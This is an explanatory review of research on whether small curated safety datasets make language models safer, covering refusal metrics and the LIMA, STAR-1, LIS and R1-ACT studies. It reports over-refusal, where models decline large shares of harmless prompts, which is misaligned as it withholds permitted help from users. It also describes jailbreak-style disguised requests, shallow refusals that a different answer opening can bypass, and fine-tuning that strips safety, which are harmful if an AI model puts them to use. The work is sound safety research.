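# Do small curated datasets make safer language models than large-scale instruction tuning? How the comparisons go wrong

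## What does the claim say, and how is it tested?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Developers train these models further so that they answer questions usefully and refuse harmful requests, such as for help with a burglary or a poisoning. Nobody has settled how much training data a model needs to learn to refuse. Since 2023, a series of papers has reported that a small curated set (roughly ten to a few thousand training examples, selected or written for quality) gives a model better safety scores than a dataset many times larger, or better scores than the version the developer released. If that is right, making a model safer takes little data, and anyone who adapts an openly available model can do it in an afternoon. But the papers base this claim on comparisons between models that usually differ in more than the size of a training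 set.

### How a model learns to refuse

In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a developer runs a very large body of text through the model and adjusts its weights (internal numbers) to improve its predictions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) openly documents this stage for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) and, for the larger model, took about 47 of the 56 days of training. The result is a base model, which continues text and does not follow instructions, as the researchers' guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains. A base model also reproduces the misinformation and abuse in its training text.

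Post-training covers whatever the developer does next, and it usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects prompts, each with a good response, and adjusts the weights so that the model gives those responses a higher probability. *Value Drifts* (2025), a study of post-training, gives the loss, the quantity that training drives down, as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$$

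Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the response to it, $D$ the dataset, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to that response. Researchers call this instruction tuning when the examples pair instructions of all kinds with answers, and safety fine-tuning when the prompts are harmful or borderline and the responses show how to handle them. The formula is the same for both, so the model is trained to imitate a refusal in the same way as any other response.

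Developers do instruction tuning on a large scale. *Instella* (2025) trained its 3-billion-parameter model on 2.3 million instruction–response pairs, going through them three times. It then added preference tuning, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, to make the output helpful, accurate and safe. Many developers also use reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more probable. The result is an instruct model, trained on a large dataset to follow instructions and behave safely. Some developers also release a reasoning model, which writes out a chain of reasoning before its answer. Olmo 3, for example, comes in base, instruct and reasoning versions.

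"Large-scale" training may include a small set of safety demonstrations, with much more data added later. Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) describes how the developers gathered only a few thousand demonstrations of safe answers, saw the model generalise from them, and then switched to reinforcement learning from human feedback to get more nuanced responses. In one experiment on that system, they raised the safety data from nothing to about 100,000 samples, alongside about 900,000 for helpfulness.

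### Two prompts on their way to a score

A tester who wants to know how safe a model is might ask it how to kill a person and how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). The pair comes from *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which contains 250 harmless prompts that look alarming and 200 harmful ones that differ from them by a few words.

The model answers each prompt. Testers often make it choose the most probable token at every step so that the result does not depend on random sampling. A judge, which is another model or a classifier, then labels each answer as safe or unsafe. If the model explains how to kill a person, the judge should label the answer "unsafe". For the Python question, the judge should instead label whether the model refused. Röttger and colleagues found that "refused" and "complied" were not enough, because some answers did both, for instance by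 objecting that killing time at an airport is unsafe and then suggesting ways to pass the time. They called this partial refusal, and a tester has to decide whether to count it as a refusal.

Two rates summarize the labels across many prompts. The unsafe rate $U$ is the share of answers to harmful prompts that the judge labels unsafe. Some papers instead report the safety rate, $1-U$. The over-refusal rate $O$ is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses.

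A model can get $U$ to zero simply by refusing everything, but as Röttger and colleagues point out, such a model is useless. Some current models have a milder form of this problem. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) tested open models on translated variants of 200 harmful requests in a 60-language benchmark, and on harmless counterparts of those requests. Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B both had an unsafe rate of 0.4%, but Qwen refused 3.5% of the harmless requests and GPT-OSS refused 31.8%. Some of those refusals may have been reasonable, since human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked, but both models faced the same prompts.

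A high refusal rate does not by itself show that a model is safe. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test with biological research prompts, Kimi K2.6 refused more often than any other model tested but scored close to zero on Youden's J, which is zero when a model refuses harmful and harmless prompts at the same rate.

Some papers therefore fold both rates into one number. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, use an F1 score:

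$$F_1 = \frac{2(1-U)(1-O)}{(1-U)+(1-O)}$$

They call $1-U$ recall and $1-O$ precision. The second name is loose, because precision normally means the share of refusals that were justified, which depends on how many harmful prompts the test contains, while $1-O$ does not. A model that refuses everything gets an F1 of zero. On a scale of 100, Qwen's two rates give an F1 of 98.0 and those of GPT-OSS give 81.0 (own calculation). The formula also gives the two rates equal weight, though a hospital and a games company would probably want different weights.

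### Three claims under one slogan

"Less is more" can mean that a small curated set beats a larger safety dataset. Li and colleagues claim this for 2,400 examples against as many as 262,000. To show it, a researcher has to train the same starting model on each dataset and test the resulting models on held-out benchmarks, whose prompts, sources and generation process played no part in building or tuning the training set. The researcher also has to choose the training settings carefully. At the same batch size, five passes through 40,000 examples involve forty times as many weight updates as five passes through 1,000, so if the larger dataset does worse, the cause could be overlong training.

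Even then, the result would not show that curation caused the difference. To test that, the researcher needs a size-matched baseline, a model trained on an equally large random sample of the competing dataset. If this baseline does as well as the model trained on curated data, curation did not help. If the curated model does better, the cause is still unclear when the two datasets come from different sources, because the prompts, the writer of the answers and the selection all differ. Using a random sample from the same pool the curators picked from would isolate the effect of selection.

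The claim can also mean that a model trained on a small set is safer than the developer's own instruct model. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports this result for a set of 1,000 examples. A fair test of both models is enough to show which is safer, but not to show that the safety data caused the difference. The instruct model went through several stages of training, most of them for mathematics, code and conversation, and its developer may have drawn the line between acceptable and unacceptable requests in a different place from the test. To isolate the effect of the data, a researcher would have to rebuild the instruct model from its base and change only the safety examples. Few developers publish enough for that, though the developer of Olmo 3 does.

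A more modest claim is that adding a few hundred safety examples to ordinary instruction data makes a model safer. The usual reference is *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023). More recently, *AnswerCarefully* (2025) tried the same approach in Japanese, mixing a safety set with general instruction data that included 19,047 samples in each of two languages. Testing this claim means comparing a model trained with the extra examples to an otherwise identical one trained without them, and checking that the model has not started refusing harmless requests. *AnswerCarefully* checked for such refusals with a general conversation benchmark, which is a weak check because few of its questions are likely to look alarming.

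This last claim is the easiest to establish. It doesn't compare small datasets with large ones, because the safety examples are added to tens of thousands of others. It is still used to support the stronger claims. Li and colleagues cite Bianchi and colleagues for the finding that more than 2,000 safety examples increase over-refusal, and take it as a reason to build a compact, high-quality set. But Bianchi and colleagues compared adding a little safety data with adding none. They never trained on more than 2,000 safety examples, and they drew their training questions at random from an existing collection.

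### Where the idea came from

The slogan "less is more" goes back to *LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment* (2023). *LIMA* fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, with the ordinary supervised loss and no reinforcement learning. Human raters judged the resulting model's answers to be as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases and Google Bard's in 58%. The paper explained this with the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people. In a side experiment on smaller models, training on up to sixteen times as many examples from the same source did not improve the grades ChatGPT gave the answers.

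Those results concern the quality of answers to mostly innocent requests. Only 13 of LIMA's 1,000 training examples concerned safety. The test set included 30 potentially sensitive prompts, and LIMA answered 80% of them safely, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, so four of its six unsafe answers were to malicious prompts (own calculation). The model sometimes refused openly improper requests, such as one for a celebrity's address, but did worse when the intent was only implied. When a user wanted to secretly slip a sedative into the food of a neighbour's dog that barked at night, LIMA recommended an antihistamine and gave tablet strengths.

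This is weak evidence about safety, and it is no evidence about how small datasets compare with large ones, because the researchers gave no score on the 30 prompts for any competing model or for a LIMA trained without the 13 examples. Six safe answers out of ten are consistent with a true rate from about 31% to 83% (own calculation, 95% interval). Different groups of authors wrote the training and test prompts, but according to a footnote, the groups had contact beforehand. The researchers acknowledge that LIMA was less robust than commercial models and that an adversarial prompt could often bring out a weak answer.

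Later work narrowed the hypothesis. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared models fine-tuned on LIMA's thousand examples with models fine-tuned on a thousand examples of one task, either mathematics problems or multi-step questions. The task-specific models did far better on their own task. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepted that much of what alignment changes is style, but found reasoning less superficial than earlier results had suggested. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a teaching text, still presents LIMA as showing that fewer and more diverse examples improve generalisation and reduce the risk of bias.

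### What a comparison rests on

Researchers comparing two data recipes must choose a starting model, the data, the training settings, the test prompts, a judge and a summary score, and any of these choices can determine which recipe appears safer.

LIMA's thousand examples did not suit every starting model equally well. A 7-billion-parameter model could be tuned on that many, but training was more stable with at least 2,000. In *AnswerCarefully*, the second version of the safety set led to significantly fewer violations than the first, and copying the safety examples sixteen times over made the model even safer without any new examples. A paper that repeats its own set more often than its rival's could therefore report a safety gain that does not come from better data.

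The labelling method made a large difference in 2023 experiments by Röttger and colleagues, who labelled the same answers by hand, with GPT-4, and by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". The phrase search counted condolences for a dead hamster as a refusal. In the hand labels, a Mistral model with a safety instruction fully or partly refused 18.8% of the harmless prompts and GPT-4 refused 8.4%, a gap of 10.4 points. With phrase matching, the gap was only 2.0 points (own calculation). All three methods ranked the five set-ups in the same order, but most of those set-ups had widely different refusal rates, which is often not true of rival fine-tuning recipes.

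Changing the test prompts can reverse a ranking. On the original English requests in the benchmark of Neuwinger and colleagues, Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct gave no unsafe answers and Gemma-4-31B-IT gave 6.5%. On the translated variants, Olmo's rate rose to 13.7% and Gemma's fell to 4.2%. Changing the summary score can also reverse a ranking, even when the answers stay the same. On the translated variants, GPT-OSS-20B has a lower unsafe rate than Gemma (0.4% against 4.2%), but Gemma has a higher F1 score, which also takes the harmless twins into account (96.3 against 81.0, own calculation).

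## What have the leading papers reported?

Four papers, published between 2023 and late 2026, carry much of the case for small safety datasets.

### A few hundred examples among twenty thousand

Bianchi and colleagues tested how a small amount of safety data affects a model that has had almost none. They took 2,000 questions from a collection in which hired workers had tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers. They used GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, to turn each question into an instruction and write a safe response, usually a refusal. For example, a question about breaking into a house became a request for a step-by-step guide. They then mixed between 100 and 2,000 of these examples with 20,000 general instructions and trained three base models (two sizes of LLaMA and one of Falcon) on each mix.

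The smaller LLaMA model trained without safety examples gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Adding 100 safety examples lowered its harmfulness scores, and adding 500 to 1,000 lowered them substantially. These scores came from a classifier trained on human ratings of harm, and OpenAI's moderation tool showed the same trend. The abstract describes adding 3% safety examples; 500 examples make up 2.4% of the training mix and 1,000 make up 4.8% (own calculation). General ability barely changed, with accuracy on three standard question-answering tests moving by about 0.3 points at most, even with all 2,000 safety examples (own calculation).

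Adding safety examples also made the model too cautious. The model trained with 2,000 of them responded to more than half of 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest as if they were dangerous. When two of the researchers compared answers to these prompts without knowing which model had written them, they often preferred those from the model trained without safety data. The researchers suspected that the training set had too few examples of harmless requests that look harmful, and later researchers set out to supply them.

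Models trained on harmful questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on the same requests rewritten as instructions. A few hundred examples made a large difference, but part of what the models learned depended on how the requests were phrased. These 2023 models also had a lot of room to improve, because they otherwise complied with almost anything.

### Three ways to choose from a large pool

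In the later papers, most of the work goes into choosing the examples.

For STAR-1, Wang and colleagues filtered for quality. They pooled 529,816 harmful requests from 18 existing sources and removed duplicates and near-duplicates by comparing word sequences, vocabulary and meaning, which left 40,961. GPT-4o sorted these into eight categories, such as self-harm and privacy, and the researchers had written a policy for each category that set out the aim and the rules for responding. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, then received each request with the relevant policy and wrote out its reasoning and an answer. In one example, a user wants witnesses' addresses in order to threaten them, and R1 reasons that the harassment policy applies and refuses. Each training example contains the request, the reasoning and the answer but not the policy, so a model trained on it has to learn to recall the rules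 without being shown them.

GPT-4o then scored every example from 0 to 10 on safety, on its use of the relevant rules and on the soundness of its reasoning. About 6% (own calculation), or 2,368 examples, scored 10 on all three. To cut these to 1,000 without losing variety, the researchers gave each example a discard score by multiplying the share of examples from the same source by the share in the same category. The discard score was zero if either share was below average. They removed the example with the highest discard score and repeated this until 1,000 remained.

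Li and colleagues selected examples for coverage instead. Their dataset, Less is Safer (LIS), has 2,400 examples, half of them harmful requests and half harmless requests that look harmful. They picked the harmful half with a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates a language model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to a recognisable subject. For example, one in the paper responds to biological weapons and another to punctuation.

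The researchers ran harmful prompts and ordinary instructions through Llama 3.1 8B and counted how often each feature was active. If $p_j$ is the share of prompts that activate feature $j$, its safety score is

$$\text{Score}(j) = \log\frac{p_j^{\text{safe}}}{1-p_j^{\text{safe}}} - \log\frac{p_j^{\text{gen}}}{1-p_j^{\text{gen}}}$$

where "safe" stands for the safety dataset and "gen" for the general one (a small constant, omitted here, keeps the terms finite). A feature with a positive score counts as safety-related. The biological weapons feature scores 15.19 and the punctuation feature −7.27. Because the formula compares odds, a rare feature can still score highly if ordinary instructions hardly ever activate it.

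An algorithm then picks prompts one at a time, each time taking the one that adds the most new safety features per word. Without the adjustment for length, long prompts would rank higher simply because they activate more features. A 17-word question about escaping justice for corporate fraud came 8th. A 212-word request that repeatedly returned to justifying violent protests came 18,773rd, at the bottom of the pool. The first 1,200 prompts, all from an existing dataset called TRIDENT-Edge, became the harmful half of LIS.

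For the harmless half, the researchers started with 1,200 mildly alarming prompts from another existing collection and had a group of models rewrite them:

- The Generator makes the prompt look riskier.
- The Guard, a safety classifier, checks the result. If it raises no flag, the Generator tries again.
- The Judge looks at each flagged prompt and decides whether it is really harmful. If it is, the Generator makes it harmless again.
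- The Response-Writer answers the prompts that pass, helping with the harmless part and declining or redirecting the rest.

Gemini 3.0 Flash, a Google model, filled every role except the Guard. The Generator's instructions include an example question about how to clean up spilled alcohol in a bar without anyone noticing. A professional annotator checked 200 of the finished prompts and accepted 91% as harmless but likely to provoke a refusal. At that rate, about 108 of the 1,200 would be unsuitable (own calculation). The researchers chose an equal split after trying 15 mixes on validation prompts from the same sources.

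Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, based their choice on the weaknesses of reasoning models. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state at a given token and estimates how likely the model is to refuse. In several poorly aligned reasoning models, this estimate rose while the model was reasoning about a harmful request, stayed high, and then dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. The researchers measured the drop with a misalignment score,

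$$\text{MS} = I - I'$$

where $I$ is the probe's estimate on the plateau and $I'$ its estimate at the end. From about 40,000 training examples in WildJailbreak, a public safety dataset, they kept the 700 with the largest drop. STAR-1 and LIS are fixed datasets that anyone can download or copy. This method needs access to a model's internal states, which developers of closed models rarely give to outsiders.

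### Safer than the developer's own model

Wang and colleagues tested STAR-1 on five reasoning models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek had made these models by training Qwen and Llama models to imitate R1's reasoning. Fine-tuning took only 40 weight updates, or 45 minutes on eight graphics processors for the 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers then gave each model 1,033 harmful prompts from four benchmarks and used Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, to judge the answers.

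The average safety rate rose by 40 points across the five models, from 35.8% to 90.3% for the smallest and from 68.4% to 96.1% for the largest. All five also scored 8.1 to 12.6 points higher than the instruct model of the same family and size (own calculation). This is the paper's most striking result, because the instruct models had been through their developers' full safety training. However, those models date from 2024, so the result does not show how STAR-1 compares with developers' current training.

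Reasoning ability fell by 1.1 points on average but rose slightly in the largest model. *Beyond SFT* (2025), by a different team, provides some support for this part of the claim. It found that training on STAR-1 left reasoning close to the base model's level, while two other safety datasets lowered it noticeably, especially on competition mathematics.

The researchers single out the largest model, which has the highest safety rate, at 96.1% compared with 88.0% for its instruct counterpart. The table splits this lead of 8.1 percentage points into four parts. The last two columns are this report's own calculations.

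| Benchmark | Prompts | Instruct model (% safe) | With STAR-1 (% safe) | Lead (points) | Share of total lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 99.4 | 100.0 | 0.6 | 2% |
| JBB-Behaviors | 100 | 97.0 | 99.0 | 2.0 | 6% |
| WildChat | 370 | 85.9 | 91.6 | 5.7 | 18% |
| WildJailbreak | 250 | 69.6 | 93.6 | 24.0 | 74% |
| Average | – | 88.0 | 96.1 | 8.1 | – |

About three quarters of the lead comes from WildJailbreak, a test of 250 harmful requests that a language model has disguised with tricks taken from real conversations. Without it, the average lead would be 2.8 points (own calculation). WildChat contains toxic messages that real users sent to OpenAI's chatbots. StrongREJECT and JBB-Behaviors consist mostly of plain harmful requests, and the instruct model already handled nearly all of them safely, so a large lead wasn't possible on those two tests.

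The researchers gave each benchmark equal weight, but counting individual answers produces much the same result. The STAR-1 model gave about 85 more safe answers than the instruct model, and 60 of them were on WildJailbreak (own calculation). At the other four model sizes, WildJailbreak supplied between 51% and 74% of the lead (own calculation).

The WildJailbreak gap is still real and large. The instruct model gave 174 safe answers out of 250, and the STAR-1 model gave 234. Disguised requests are fair to test, since people who want harmful help do disguise what they ask for. But the evidence shows only that 1,000 examples made this model much better at handling one kind of disguised request and slightly better elsewhere, which is a narrower claim than "safer than the instruct model". The headline result therefore depends heavily on whether the WildJailbreak test was fair. WildJailbreak is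 one of the 18 sources of STAR-1's training prompts, although the researchers removed close matches to the test.

The instruct models could also be made safer. Wang and colleagues removed the reasoning from STAR-1 and trained three instruct models on the answers alone. The average safety rate rose by 14.3 points, and each model became safer than the reasoning model of the same size trained on full STAR-1. This suggests using a small curated set in addition to large-scale training rather than as a replacement for it.

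Wang and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version of the paper in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, with the same headline figures. They have also released the 1,000 examples, the pool of 41,000 and all five trained models on the project's website, so other researchers can test the models on their own prompts.

### Better than a much larger safety dataset

A small dataset that beats an instruct model might still do worse than a larger safety dataset. Wang and colleagues briefly tested this on their two smallest models, where STAR-1 beat SafeChain, a safety dataset with 40,000 examples, by about 21 points. Li and colleagues made it their main question and present the strongest version of the claim. They trained the same starting models with the same settings on each dataset, and scored over-refusal as well as unsafe answers.

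They started with Qwen3.5-9B-Base and Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model that they had first trained on general instructions with no safety data. The table gives the average unsafe rate across six sets of harmful prompts, the average over-refusal rate across five sets of harmless ones, and the F1 score that combines them. The two rates were calculated for this report from the published recall and precision.

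| Training set | Examples | Llama: unsafe | Llama: over-refusal | Llama: F1 | Qwen: unsafe | Qwen: over-refusal | Qwen: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIS | 2,400 | 4.4% | 27.7% | 82.32 | 9.7% | 15.9% | 87.09 |
| WildJailbreak | 262,000 | 10.8% | 28.5% | 79.38 | 10.1% | 28.5% | 79.67 |
| TRIDENT-Core | 26,000 | 2.5% | 50.7% | 65.48 | 3.9% | 37.4% | 75.83 |
| TRIDENT-Edge | 19,000 | 2.0% | 49.2% | 66.96 | 2.8% | 40.3% | 73.95 |

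LIS has the highest F1 on both models. It beats WildJailbreak, a dataset more than a hundred times its size, by 2.9 points on Llama and 7.4 on Qwen (own calculation). On Llama, the LIS model refused harmless prompts about as often as the WildJailbreak model but gave fewer than half as many unsafe answers. On Qwen, the unsafe rates were almost equal, and LIS scored higher because its model refused fewer harmless prompts.

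Despite its name, "Less is Safer" (LIS) produced more unsafe answers than the two TRIDENT datasets on both starting models, and on Qwen the difference was large (9.7% against 2.8% and 3.9%). The TRIDENT datasets scored lower on F1 because the resulting models also refused 37% to 51% of the harmless prompts. Half of LIS consists of harmless prompts that look harmful, while TRIDENT contains none. The result is therefore evidence about the effect of a dataset's contents at least as much as its size. Li and colleagues found the same within their own method, since LIS lost much of its F1 score when they trained on harmful requests alone.

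They also report that LIS took far less computing time than WildJailbreak, at 0.99 GPU-hours against 289.2. The WildJailbreak figure is for its original recipe, which starts from a base model and mixes in a general instruction dataset. The LIS figure leaves out the general instruction training that the model had already received. Training on a smaller dataset does take less computing time, but these figures exaggerate the saving.

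### Nearly as safe with 700 examples

Yin and colleagues, by contrast, claim only that their 700 examples give safety comparable to the full 40,000 at lower cost. They fine-tuned two of DeepSeek's reasoning models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on each set. They then tested the models on plain requests from JailbreakBench and disguised ones from WildJailbreak, using a newer version of Llama Guard to judge the responses.

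| Unsafe rate | Before training | 40,000 examples | 700 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench, 8B model | 32.0% | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| JailbreakBench, 7B model | 31.2% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| WildJailbreak, 8B model | 19.0% | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| WildJailbreak, 7B model | 38.0% | 1.0% | 6.0% |

Averaged over the four rows, the unsafe rate fell from about 30% to 1.6% with the full dataset and to 5.0% with 700 examples (own calculation). The small set therefore achieved 88% of the improvement with less than 2% of the data, but it left about three times as many unsafe answers and did worse than the full set in every row. The researchers say in the introduction that their method brings the rate below 5%, but only one of the four figures in their table is below 5%.

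The models trained on 700 examples did score higher on two tests of knowledge and reasoning than those trained on all 40,000, by between 0.1 and 1.8 points (own calculation). For someone adapting a model on a small budget, that and the shorter training time may justify a few more unsafe answers. A company with millions of users might well prefer the full dataset, which is already public. Whether 5.0% is comparable to 1.6% depends on how large a gap a developer will accept, and Yin and colleagues set no margin for calling the two rates comparable.

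## Why can a few examples change a safety score so much?

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning adds very little to what a model learned in pretraining. A pretrained model already represents harmful and harmless requests differently, and it can continue a refusal once one has begun. A few examples are enough to connect these two abilities, so that the model starts refusing when a request looks harmful. If this explanation is right, the safety score depends at least as much on the pretrained model as on the examples, and ten examples might do nearly as well as a thousand.

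### Ten examples instead of a thousand

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tried this with s1.1-7B, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it on three safety sets of about 1,000 examples each, and then on only ten examples from each set. The sets were STAR-1; DirectRefusal, which answers harmful requests with a short fixed line of reasoning and a refusal; and R1-ACT, whose reasoning includes a sentence on whether the request is harmful. They measured the safety rate on 663 harmful prompts from JBB-Behaviors, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, and used XSTest to see how many harmless prompts each model still answered. The F1 column is this report's own calculation from the two rates.

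| Training set | Examples | Safety rate | Harmless prompts answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 38.3% | 100.0% | 55.4 |
| DirectRefusal | 1,000 | 99.5% | 49.8% | 66.4 |
| DirectRefusal | 10 | 89.3% | 51.8% | 65.6 |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 98.4% | 49.2% | 65.6 |
| STAR-1 | 10 | 98.2% | 30.2% | 46.2 |
| R1-ACT | 959 | 98.4% | 81.2% | 89.0 |
| R1-ACT | 10 | 88.4% | 43.8% | 58.6 |

With DirectRefusal and R1-ACT, ten examples produced about 83% of the full set's gain in safety. With STAR-1, they produced practically all of it, and the models trained on ten examples and on the full set each gave 651 safe answers out of 663 (own calculations). Ten examples therefore matched the full set in only one of the three cases. With DirectRefusal, the unsafe rate was 10.7% after ten examples and 0.5% after 1,000, a large difference for anyone deploying the model. Xie and colleagues give only one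 result for each set of ten, and a different ten might have done better or worse.

The harmless prompts give a different picture. Before safety training, the model answered all of them. After ten STAR-1 examples it answered 30.2%, and its F1 was lower than that of the untrained model, which gave unsafe answers to most harmful prompts. With R1-ACT, the share fell from 81.2% to 43.8% when the researchers cut the set to ten. All ten of those examples were harmful requests, while the full set also contains harmless ones, and Xie and colleagues blame the fall on this. The model had seen the assessment sentence only in front of refusals. When they read the answers of the models trained on DirectRefusal and STAR-1, they found stock phrases from the training data, such as "I should not answer this question". (The full sets also cost the model some of its reasoning ability.)

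A high score on these harmful prompts is not evidence that one dataset is better designed than another, because very different datasets all score near the maximum. Wang and colleagues filtered a very large pool to build STAR-1, yet ten of its examples did as well as all 1,000. DirectRefusal, which has no policies or case-by-case reasoning, scored a point higher than the full set.

The filtering may still have helped. Xie and colleagues took their ten examples from the finished STAR-1 set, so every one had already passed the filter. Ten random examples from the unfiltered pool would test the filter better. The recipes also produced different results on other tests. The model trained on the full R1-ACT set answered far more harmless prompts than those trained on the other two sets, and the three models scored very differently on BeaverTails, a fourth collection of harmful prompts.

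### What the model has before safety training

Kim and colleagues (2025) had earlier argued in *R1-ACT* that safety training activates something the model already has. They took 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests from WildJailbreak and asked models directly whether each was harmful. Two of DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models did about as well as instruct models of similar size. But when the researchers simply gave them harmful requests, the same two complied with more than 80%.

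The researchers then put a sentence in front of each request, asking the model to decide whether the request was harmful before responding. Without any further training, compliance fell from 80.2% to 54.6% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 82.7% to 51.0% in the 8-billion-parameter one. In and colleagues conclude that reasoning models have enough safety knowledge but fail to use it while working on a task.

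The prompt test supports this only in part, since both models still complied with more than half of the harmful requests. The team's ablation, which added the parts of the method one at a time, also suggests that a model can reach a low unsafe rate without assessing harm. Training on plain refusals, with no reasoning about harmfulness, cut compliance from about 79% to 3.3% in the smaller model and 2.1% in the larger. With the complete R1-ACT method, compliance was 17.1% and 9.8%.

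Adding the assessment step to the refusals made the models more cautious with harmless prompts, and they answered only 22.4% and 25.2% of them. After the researchers added 100 harmless examples, the models answered 69.6% and 88.0%. So the refusals were enough to lower the unsafe rate, but the models learned when not to refuse mostly from the harmless examples.

More examples of the wrong kind made little difference. When In and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on all 40,000 SafeChain examples, compliance was 70.0%, compared with 70.6% when they used only 1,000 of them. SafeChain consists of R1's own reasoning and answers, filtered by a safety classifier, and In and colleagues argue that such data mostly teaches a model to keep reasoning as it did before.

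*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports results from probes trained on the internal states of four base models. On XSTest, where harmful and harmless prompts share the same alarming words, the probes reached an AUC of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for a classifier given only the text. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.

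On OR-Bench, a second collection of prompts, the probes' AUC dropped to between 0.67 and 0.84, and they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful. Base models therefore contain a signal that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, but part of it reflects only how alarming a prompt sounds. If training on a few refusals makes a model act on that signal, it should have a low unsafe rate but over-refuse often, as Xie and colleagues found. The match is suggestive, but a probe shows only that the information is present, and Tsatsos did not measure whether the models use it when they refuse.

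### How deep does the refusal go?

An older experiment suggests that training may only need to change how a model begins its answers. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful requests to two base models that had not been trained to refuse. Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them. When the researchers started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the model continue, the figure was 2.1%. For Gemma-7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%.

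Qi and colleagues then compared base models with their safety-trained versions at each position in a harmful answer, using

$$D_k = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the answer before position $k$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two models' next-token probabilities differ. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. They called this shallow safety alignment. A shallowly aligned model refuses because it has learned to begin with a refusal. If something makes it begin differently, it behaves much like the base model.

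Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a reason. Training on a refusal covers every token in it, but once the answer has started with "I cannot", a base model already finds the rest fairly predictable, so the later tokens have little to teach. They prove that if the model gives some token a probability above $1-\epsilon$, then

$$\|\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{:t})\| < C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$$

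The left side describes how strongly a small change in the weights affects the prediction at that point, and $C$ is a constant. As the model approaches certainty, $\epsilon$ goes to zero and so does the effect of training.

Real models are not that certain. In the measurements of Lyu and colleagues, the probability rose sharply after the opening tokens but levelled off at around 0.5. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the bound is $C$, so it guarantees no reduction (own calculation). The researchers say that their data support only a softer version of the assumption. Their explanation is plausible and would account for why so few examples suffice, but the theorem does not establish it for real models.

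Safety training can affect more than the opening words of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how far it lowers the log-probability of each token in an unsafe answer. At positions 20 to 100, the average reduction was 3.3 with the baseline method and 9.0 with training in stages. Even the baseline's reduction makes a token about 27 times less likely (own calculation, assuming natural logarithms). Training a model to reason about safety also affects where the change appears. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found that the change was spread across a written assessment before the decision to answer, then faded, while *SAVeR²* (2026) reports that it lasted through both the reasoning and the answer.

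The internal signal also lasts beyond the opening. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn at different points in an answer and read the model's internal state there. Harmful and harmless cases became easier to tell apart as the answer went on. So the information a model needs to stop can still be available well into a harmful answer.

A safety rate on ordinary harmful prompts doesn't distinguish shallow refusals from deep ones, because models with either kind start their responses by refusing. Xie and colleagues call the effect of their ten examples "surface-level safety", and the stock phrases fit that description.

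### Restoring safety and creating it

The most extreme result in this literature used only one example. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, took models that their developers had already made safe and damaged their safety by training them on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. They then trained each damaged model for ten passes on a single refusal to the question "How can I bypass system security checks?" The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded.

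| Model | Originally | After harmful training | After one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |

Each model returned to roughly its own earlier level, or slightly better. The refusal was the same in all three cases, so it can't explain why Mistral ended at 16.4% and Llama at zero. The models themselves differed, including in the safety training their developers had given them. The result was similar after 1,000 harmful examples. GPT-4.1, a newer model, went from 96.4% back to zero with ten safe examples, the minimum its developer's service accepts.

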